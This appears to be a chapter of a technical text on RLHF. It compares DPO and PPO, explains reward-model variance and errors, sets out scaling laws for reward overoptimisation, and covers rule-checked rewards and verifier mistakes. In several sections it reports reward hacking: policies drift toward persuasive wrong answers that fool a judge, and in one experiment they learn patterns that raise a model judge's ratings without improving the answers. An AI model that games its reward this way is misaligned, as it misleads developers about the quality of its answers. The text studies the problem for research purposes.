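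The result is mainly about recognising good answers, because it measured accuracy on tasks such as picking the better of two summaries. Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in line with that accuracy.

The result for two-outcome tasks is compatible with the worked example, where answers are also just right or wrong, because the comparison behind that result involved no reinforcement learning. In the worked example, the gains come from applying the judge to new answers that the model has written. A judge can be useful for that even if training it was no better than imitation at teaching a network to recognise a correct answer.

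### Direct preference optimisation against PPO

DPO lies between imitation and reinforcement learning, because it learns from rejected answers as well as preferred ones but normally never samples from the model it is training. Its loss for one comparison has the same form as a reward model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

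The loss replaces the reward model's score with β times the log of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when training began. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response $y_w$ and halved that of the rejected response $y_l$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference inside the brackets is 0.14, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers $y_w$ is only 53%, and the loss continues to raise the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$.

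DPO takes less compute than PPO, partly because the policy generates no new responses during training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this saving lowers performance by applying both methods to the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with the same five preference datasets, and evaluating the resulting models on 11 benchmarks.

PPO had the higher average score on all five datasets, but its lead was only 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.7. It did better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse at truthfulness (by 2.5). Factual knowledge barely changed under either method. The PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems, which Ivison and colleagues suggest may explain the gain in reasoning.

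The choice of preference data mattered much more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before any preference training. On this evidence, a developer with poor preference data would gain more by improving it than by switching from DPO to PPO.

Tülu 2 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, so the size of the difference may not carry over to current models. The experiment also changed two things at once, because PPO uses a different update rule from DPO and trains on the policy's own responses. Later experiments separated the effects of these two changes.

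### Why a reward model helps when it adds no information

From the standpoint of information theory, PPO should not have beaten DPO. Its reward model's only information about people's preferences came from the same comparisons that DPO used, and no person judged the policy's new responses. By the data processing inequality, processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its source, so passing the comparisons through a reward model can lose information about those preferences but cannot add any.

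*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) formalises this puzzle. It proves that reinforcement learning against the reward model and DPO arrive at exactly the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions, the policy network can represent the best policy, and optimisation is perfect. The first condition is plausible because developers often build both networks from the same checkpoint.

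They then looked for where practice departs from the theorem, using the Reddit summarisation task and the open Pythia models. They used the DPO loss for both methods so the update rule could not explain any difference. The offline version trained on the original comparisons. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became the new preferred and rejected summaries. Both versions used the same settings and number of training steps.

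With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the online version's win rate was 10–12 percentage points higher at every amount of preference data tested. A round of online training even improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, although the reward model had been trained on the same comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues tested several possible explanations. One was that extra samples make optimisation easier, even if they contain no new information. But when they added prompts and nearly tripled the training set, the win rate hardly changed. Another was that reward models make better use of varied data. But online training still improved the model trained offline when they used a narrow dataset of summaries from a single model. Better control of the KL divergence could not be the whole explanation either, because both versions used the same penalty.

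An older argument, from robotics, is that a learner needs practice with its own mistakes. A car trained only on good driving has no examples of how to return to the road after drifting off it. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to language models, which can't delete a token once they have written it. Their objection seems weaker for recent reasoning models, which often correct their own errors a few lines after making them.

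The evidence supported one of the proposed explanations, at least partly. The reward model generalised better than the DPO policy, whose probabilities the researchers used as scores. The reward model predicted unseen preferences more accurately and picked better summaries in best-of-n sampling. But both models started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same data, so this difference also needed an explanation.

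The favoured explanation is the generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, a network can learn to judge routes from a modest number of comparisons, because it only has to learn that a route should reach the exit without passing through walls. To learn to produce routes directly, it needs examples that settle which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones, so if judging is simple and producing answers is not, the comparisons may be enough to train the judge but not to train a model to produce good answers directly. Reinforcement learning then uses computation to find a policy that the judge scores highly, which limits the search to policies that are best according to some simple judge.

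DPO can't use this shortcut because its implied reward is a sum of terms, one for each token, and each term is correct only if it accounts for everything that could follow that token. Learning those terms amounts to learning the policy itself, which is the harder task. The theorem's equivalence still holds in theory, but finding the best policy for a reward requires a difficult search, while DPO's implied reward can be computed from the policy's probabilities with just a logarithm.

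If summaries are easier to judge than to write, a small reward model should be good enough. Reward models much smaller than the policy did pick summaries about as well as ones of the same size, and much larger ones were no better. If the explanation is right, the online advantage should also vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases. In the first, they limited summaries to two words, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by the words it shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training gave no improvement in this case, while a second pass of offline DPO gave a slight one.

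Both tests came out as predicted, but each result has another possible interpretation. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. A reward model that can't predict the reference summary will also predict ROUGE-L badly, so training against it could fail for that reason alone. The hypothesis also implies that the two methods should converge with unlimited preference data, but the gap between them didn't shrink at the data sizes available. All the experiments concern summaries. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others, and they didn't test its prediction that the advantage should be larger on long tasks that require planning.

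### Accuracy and the speed of learning

The evidence that a more accurate judge produces a better model is weak, although we would expect it to if the judge is what makes the method work. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on more varied data, which raised its score on RewardBench, a benchmark of how often reward models rank pairs of responses correctly, from 61.0 to 79.8. Yet the policy trained against it averaged 61.6 on their tests, compared with 62.2 for the policy trained against the original. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the policy's accuracy on school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but the policy's average across all tests rose by only 0.6 points.

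One reason is that accuracy takes account only of the order of the scores. A reward model that gives every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.50 is perfectly accurate, but a policy gradient depends on the size of the differences, and here they are tiny. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, which is how widely the scores vary across the responses that the policy is likely to write:

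$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores across the model's answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. If a model is right 20% of the time and right answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones, the variance is 0.16. If the gap is only 0.01, the variance is 0.000016, which is 10,000 times smaller, so the minimum training time is about 22 times longer. The bound applies to the true ("gold") reward as well as to the reward model's score, which is a proxy for it.

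In this small example, multiplying every score by 100 would solve the problem, and developers commonly put rewards on a standard scale. But rescaling doesn't help when a reward model's scores vary widely across responses in general but hardly at all across the ones this policy writes. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and be nearly useless for another. In the extreme case, such as GRPO's eight equally good answers, the variance is zero and the policy learns nothing.

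Razin and colleagues also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The inaccurate model ranks at most a fraction $2/N$ of pairs correctly, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. That is also the share of pairs that contain any given response. So a reward model could be useful if it scored one excellent response far above the rest, even if it ranked all the remaining pairs wrongly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that training on a proxy could work better than training on the gold reward if the proxy had higher variance. These results are mostly about speed. Accuracy still matters because it determines whether a higher proxy reward also means a higher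 gold reward.

### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Accuracy also counts all of a reward model's mistakes equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that the effects of these mistakes on training differ greatly. If a response gets a wrong score that is still below the policy's current average, training will usually make the response rarer anyway, so the mistake is harmless unless the response was actually the best one. A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect.

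Other errors can help, because a policy can get stuck on answers that are only fairly good. In one of their demonstrations, the policy starts with a 5% chance of giving the best answer, a 50% chance of giving a mediocre one, and a 45% chance of giving one of three bad ones. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, which makes the average reward 0. In this simplified setting, the push on each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

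| | Push on the best answer | Push on the mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Mediocre answer wrongly scored −1 | 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 | 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05 |

With the true rewards, training pushes the policy toward the mediocre answer eight times as strongly as toward the best one, because the policy gives the mediocre answer more often. Soon the policy gives it almost every time, so the reward variance is close to zero and progress nearly stops. With the wrong score, the policy moves straight to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by the correct score can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The same mechanism makes some modest errors harmful. If the reward model gives a common bad answer a moderately high score, the policy can get stuck on that answer, even if the best answer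 scores higher.

A similar effect appeared in an experiment with rule-checked rewards. A small Qwen3 model received prompts with two extra instructions, such as to start the response with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When each instruction earned half the reward, the model could end up following only the easier one. When only full compliance earned a reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With other pairs of instructions, partial credit worked well and all-or-nothing rewards sometimes failed, so neither scheme is always better.

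Shang and colleagues also tested how well benchmark accuracy predicts the results of training. They trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with another reward model, ArmoRM, which stood in for the gold reward. They also used ArmoRM's preferences to calculate each reward model's accuracy on prompts from RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. This accuracy correlated negatively with the improvement in the policies. Three of the reward models illustrate the problem, listed here with their published RewardBench 2 scores and the rise in ArmoRM's score that each produced:

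| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 84.1 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 2.18 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 39.0 | 0.22 | −1.95 | 0.28 | −0.97 |
| RM-Gemma 2B | 30.6 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.01 |

For three of the four policies, the reward model with the lowest published score produced a larger improvement than the one with the highest. The InternLM2 reward model made two policies much worse but was the best of the 13 for OLMo. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted improvement better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. Ignoring the errors that the paper's theory classes as harmless usually improved the prediction further, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

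These comparisons depend heavily on which model provides the gold reward. When Shang and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with the Skywork 8B model and repeated the test on the smaller Llama, the five best reward models were all from the Skywork family, and RM-Gemma came second to last. However, a GPT judge agreed with ArmoRM in all four cases about whether RM-Gemma or Skywork 8B had produced the better policy. The policies were also small, and training lasted for only two passes over about 10,000 prompts. That is enough to show which reward models produce quick gains, but one that starts slowly might lead to a better policy in a longer run.

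## How much can be gained from one reward model before the gains reverse?

A fixed reward model makes the same mistakes throughout training, while the policy keeps adapting to them. Running the earlier filtering example for more rounds shows the effect. As before, 20% of the original answers are correct, and the judge approves 90% of those. Another 5% again contain the persuasive mistake, but suppose the judge now approves all of these. The other 75% contain ordinary errors, and the judge approves 15% of them.

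| Round | Correct | Ordinary errors | Persuasive errors | Average approval | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 75% | 5% | 34% | 0 |
| 2 | 71% | 7% | 22% | 87% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 74% | 1% | 25% | 92% | 1.31 |
| 10 | 58% | 0% | 42% | 94% | 1.51 |
| 20 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 97% | 1.91 |

The approval rate rises in every round, but accuracy peaks in round three, and by round twenty the model gives the persuasive wrong answer twice as often as the right one. The judge slightly prefers the persuasive errors, so the ratio of correct answers to persuasive errors starts at 4 to 1 and falls by a tenth in every round. Accuracy still rises at first because filtering also removes the ordinary errors, which are far more common. Once those are gone, each further round only replaces correct answers with persuasive errors.

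This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law cannot be used to predict how much a policy can gain before the reversal. In the example, the amount depends on how common the persuasive errors are and how strongly the judge prefers them. For a real reward model, nobody knows either number in advance.

### Measuring the reversal

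Locating the peak requires measuring the gold reward at many points in training, which would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a large reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

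The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Two simple formulas fitted the curves, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. According to these formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak of the gold reward. For reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times the value at its peak.

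For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from $n$. Picking the highest-scoring of $n$ responses multiplies the probability of a response at quantile $u$ of the scores by $nu^{n-1}$. The average logarithm of that factor, taken over the responses that win, is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.84 nats for $n = 16$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. This is much better evidence for the formula than the original fit, because a formula with two free constants can fit many curves after the fact.

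Larger reward models allowed larger gains. The constants changed smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which made it possible to predict the height of the peak for a given size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep $a$ the same for every size and let only $b$ fall as size increased. A larger reward model therefore hardly changed the early gains, but the gains continued for longer.

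More comparisons also raised the gold reward, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to pass it. The amount of divergence that is safe for one method is therefore no guide to what is safe for the other. A policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either the gold or the proxy reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

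The experiment's main limitation is that a reward model, called the gold model, defined what counted as good. The experiment therefore leaves out the errors real labellers make when they sometimes choose an answer that only appears to meet their needs. The proxies may also have shared some of the gold model's mistakes, since all were versions of GPT-3. If they did, training against a proxy would look safer in this experiment than it would if people were the final judges.

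### What the KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, did not improve the trade-off between optimisation and error. When they varied the strength of the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, much as ending the run early would have done. It raised the proxy reward at a given distance but did not measurably raise the gold reward. They left the penalty out of their other experiments, though they warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

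If the penalty only decides where training stops, it matters whether the policy stops where the theory predicts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. Partway through training, they raised the reward for headings, bold text and list markers, then continued the run at three penalty strengths, with β between 0.0025 and 0.01. The policy's use of formatting began to rise at the same rate in all three cases, but levelled off at about half the amount implied by the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, as if training had added about 0.0065 to β. In a later test, a smaller extra penalty appeared when they raised the reward for formatting, but not when they lowered it. Developers therefore can't tell from β alone how far a policy will move, and it is safer to measure the divergence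 during the run.

### Why random errors are not enough

It is tempting to blame the reversal on noise in the reward model, but ordinary noise only slows progress. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus a random error $Z$ that has nothing to do with quality, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward $\hat x$ is then

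$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the reward model's error has the same variance as quality, half of any rise in the proxy reward is a real rise in quality. If the error has nine times the variance of quality, a tenth is. The share can be tiny but is never negative, so more optimisation always helps on average. A response with a very high score probably has an error in its favour, but it is probably also better than average.

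The gold reward falls only if the reward model gives high scores to responses that are worse than the ones they replace. In the opening example, the judge's errors are concentrated on one kind of wrong answer. Gao and colleagues think the gold reward fell in their experiments mainly because optimisation produced responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra text when it is no longer useful.

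*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies an important exception to the claim about noise: heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Giving 1% of the probability to a response that used to occur once in a billion samples adds only about 0.15 nats of divergence. If the reward model overrates that response by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10 points while quality stays the same. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. With light-tailed errors, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful.

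Kwa and colleagues then searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. In those models, systematic mistakes are more likely to cause the reversal than rare, huge ones. The researchers expect that future sources of reward could have heavy tails, because many quantities in the world do.

### How the gain depends on the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of $\log M$ and $K$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence in nats.

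In their simplified model, the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. The researchers choose which pairs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards. The expected gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy then obeys

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

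The proof bounds the gain once through $K$ and once through $M$. For $K$, it uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Let $f$ be $t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the gold reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so for normal rewards the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and therefore

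$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second bound depends on $M$ because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those brings no expected gain. The best policy therefore picks the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, of which there are at most $2pM$ on average. The highest of $m$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, which gives this bound. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies whose gains grow at the same rate as the bound, even when the labels are noisy.

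The KL bound is nearly tight for best-of-16 sampling. The divergence is 1.84 nats, which limits the gain to $\sqrt{2 \times 1.84} = 1.92$ standard deviations. A perfect judge choosing from 16 responses with normally distributed scores gains 1.77 on average, so no other method with the same divergence could do much better. Doubling the bound requires four times the divergence, which for best-of-n means about 4,200 samples instead of 16.

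To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A fixed 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. For each proxy, the researchers found the $n$ at which best-of-$n$ gave the highest gold reward, and recorded that peak. They also reweighted the same responses according to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

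With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ did about as well, at 99.0%, and was marginally better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than $\log M$. This is strong evidence that the peak grows roughly logarithmically with $M$, and weaker evidence that it follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ specifically.

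The difference affects how much more data a larger gain requires. If the gain follows $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling this leading term requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, from 10,000 comparisons to $10^{16}$. If it follows $\log M$, doubling the term requires only squaring $M$, from 10,000 to 100 million. The experiment's 500-fold increase in $M$ raised $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the whole gain may not exactly double when the leading term does.

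The law has several limits. All the preferences came from a reward model. The researchers fixed the comparisons in advance, so the law doesn't cover developers who keep collecting judgements of their policy's latest outputs. They also selected or reweighted the responses of a fixed policy instead of training one. They increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the apparent effect of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts.

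The theorem limits how large the gain can be but does not describe the later decline. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, the bound stops rising. The gain from a reward model that made the best possible use of its data would also level off, because the model's scores would be right on average for whatever the policy chose. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore comes from reward models that use their data imperfectly. The law also does not give a developer a safe KL limit in nats, because that limit depends on $p$, which nobody can measure directly for a real dataset.

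### Reversal without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods overoptimise even though they have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

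Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best after only a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well, so the results support the rise and fall more than they support either formula.

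The proposed explanation is that the comparisons leave too much undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, where one labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely, so a policy that gives each of them 50% does as well as one that gives each almost nothing and C nearly everything. In practice, almost every possible response is unjudged, like C. In experiments on small artificial problems, all three methods did move a substantial amount of probability to sequences that appeared nowhere in the data.

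Penalising length did not prevent the reversal. The smallest model was worst affected, declining rapidly under all three methods, while the largest declined little or not at all under IPO. Gao and colleagues had reported that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one gained less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews this evidence, notes that their result rests on only those two sizes. It also cites work outside language modelling in which more capable agents often exploited a flawed reward more and ended with a lower true reward. It is therefore unsettled whether a stronger policy is more or less prone to overoptimisation.

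### Combining and correcting reward models

One way to delay the reversal is to use several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how they either took the lowest score or subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), combining scores cautiously in this way can greatly reduce overoptimisation, especially when the labels are noisy.

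Suppose the opening example had a second judge that approved the persuasive mistake only 15% of the time but was otherwise identical to the first. If training used the lower of the two approval rates, the persuasive mistake would count as an ordinary error, and accuracy would reach 98% after three rounds. If the mistake fooled both judges, adding the second would make no difference.

In practice, reward models make many of the same errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein et al. (2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when the members were pre-trained separately rather than fine-tuned separately from one pre-trained model. But even the more varied ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting flaws, because every member made similar errors. Separate pre-training also takes a lot of compute, and much of the later work has tried to reduce the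 compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several approaches, including one network with many scoring layers, small add-on modules for each member, and averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. These save compute, but there is less reason to expect members to make different errors when they have more in common.

A developer who knows about a flaw can try to correct the reward model itself, but usually the only way to test the correction is to run reinforcement learning again. Wang and colleagues showed that a simple calculation can predict some of the outcome. They sampled responses from the current policy, scored them with the old and new reward models, and measured how strongly each feature, such as length or the number of headings, covaried with the change in score among responses to the same prompt. This covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20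 changes for which the forecast was consistent across their starting policies, and it explained 82% of the variation in the size of the main changes.

Predicting the effect on quality was harder. The same method ranked six corrections almost perfectly by how much they changed the gap between proxy and gold reward after 20 to 30 steps (a rank correlation of 0.94). By step 200 the observed ranking had largely reversed (−0.77), so a developer who chose a correction after a short trial run would have chosen badly. The ranking did not reverse when the researchers replaced the original reward model, trained on 3,000 comparisons, with ones trained on 20,000 or 80,000. All the replacements narrowed the gap, and the one trained on 80,000 comparisons narrowed it most. These results come from one small policy and mostly one family of reward models.

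### More computation against the same reward model

The experiments so far used small models or artificial preferences. In a larger test, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models based on the GLM series, with policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters. Their reward models learned from human preferences and also from labels that marked answers to reasoning problems as correct or incorrect. These are the averages for a 9-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO, over five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge:

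| | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| 9-billion-parameter reward model | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32-billion-parameter reward model | 53.5 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model helped, but generating four times as many responses per prompt with it added only 0.1 points. GRPO gave similar results. On a test of general conversation, the smaller reward model was better, possibly because the larger one had fitted noise in people's preferences.

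Extra training prompts brought little benefit. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts, but scores on mathematics and coding improved quickly at the start and then almost stopped improving, while the reward kept rising. New prompts give the policy more to train on, but they don't improve the reward model. More training data for the reward model did make it better at picking correct answers, and new questions helped more than new solutions to existing questions.

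Larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. The gains also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, which suggests that a reward model much weaker than the policy is not the full explanation. Larger models also start with higher scores and have fewer mistakes left to correct, so the decline does not by itself prove that the method fails at scale.

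Policy training also limited the gains. As the number of samples grew, the answers the reward model chose by best-of-n improved much more than the trained policy did, so the reward model could pick out better answers than the policy had learned to give. Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance later reported a similar shortfall in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They found that RLHF did only about as well as drawing five responses from the SFT model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. By the best-of-n formula, selecting from five responses gives a divergence of just 0.81 nats from the SFT model.

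Shen and colleagues also increased the number of training prompts from one million to six million, but performance did not improve. Test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined. The reward came partly from a model judge that compared each response with a reference answer. The judge rated the policy's response above the reference on about 90% of the new prompts. When the researchers read the highly rated responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that raised the judge's rating without improving the response. This problem became more frequent and severe as the reward increased.

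The researchers could postpone the decline but not prevent it. They kept only the 10% of new prompts on which the policy's responses scored lowest, where the policy had more left to learn and showed less sign of exploiting the reward model. They also began training with coding problems, then added mathematics, then everything else. Coding came first because its scores had kept improving throughout the original run, where its reward came from running the program against tests. Together, the prompt selection and the new training order raised the test score by 1.1 points over training on the original million prompts.

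## Why did reasoning models turn to rewards checked by rules?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Their developers trained them largely with rewards like the one ByteDance used for coding. For mathematics and code, they replaced the learned reward model's score with a program that checks the result. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to succeed with this approach, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

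### How a program computes the reward

In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short program compares the contents of the box with the stored answer, 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. It ignores the rest of the response. For code, the prompt might ask for a function that returns the $n$th Fibonacci number. A program runs the function and checks that it returns 0 for $n = 0$, 1 for $n = 1$ and 55 for $n = 10$. The function usually has to pass every test to earn the reward, though some developers give partial credit.

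Training can continue for much longer against a reward checked by rules than against a learned score, which becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Checking whether a boxed answer equals 77 is as reliable at step 10,000 as at step 1, however strange the model's reasoning has become. A rule-based reward also reaches its maximum once the answer is right, whereas adding a heading or using a warmer tone can often raise a learned score slightly.

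### When the checker is wrong

These programs make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines the false positive rate $\rho^+$ as the chance that a wrong response earns the reward, and the false negative rate $\rho^-$ as the chance that a right one does not. If errors are otherwise random, a response whose true correctness $r^*$ is 0 or 1 receives an average reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\, r^*$$

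With $\rho^+ = 0.05$ and $\rho^- = 0.15$, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.05 and right answers 0.85. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction.

Real errors follow patterns that depend on the checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule-based checker with a model judge on a small Qwen model's answers to 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the model judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. The rule-based checker rejected 0.028672, for example, because the stored answer was the equal fraction 448/15625. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as another pair that such checkers struggle to match. *TinyV* (2025) found that the main cause of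 these wrongful rejections was ordinary words in the response or the stored answer.

False negatives discard some correct answers without rewarding any wrong ones. In the filtering example from the earlier sections, a judge that approved no wrong answers would bring accuracy to 100% in a single round, even if it rejected a tenth of the right ones. Developers could avoid most false negatives by training only on questions whose answers are easy to check, but *TinyV* reports that models trained this way do poorly on questions whose answers are harder to check.

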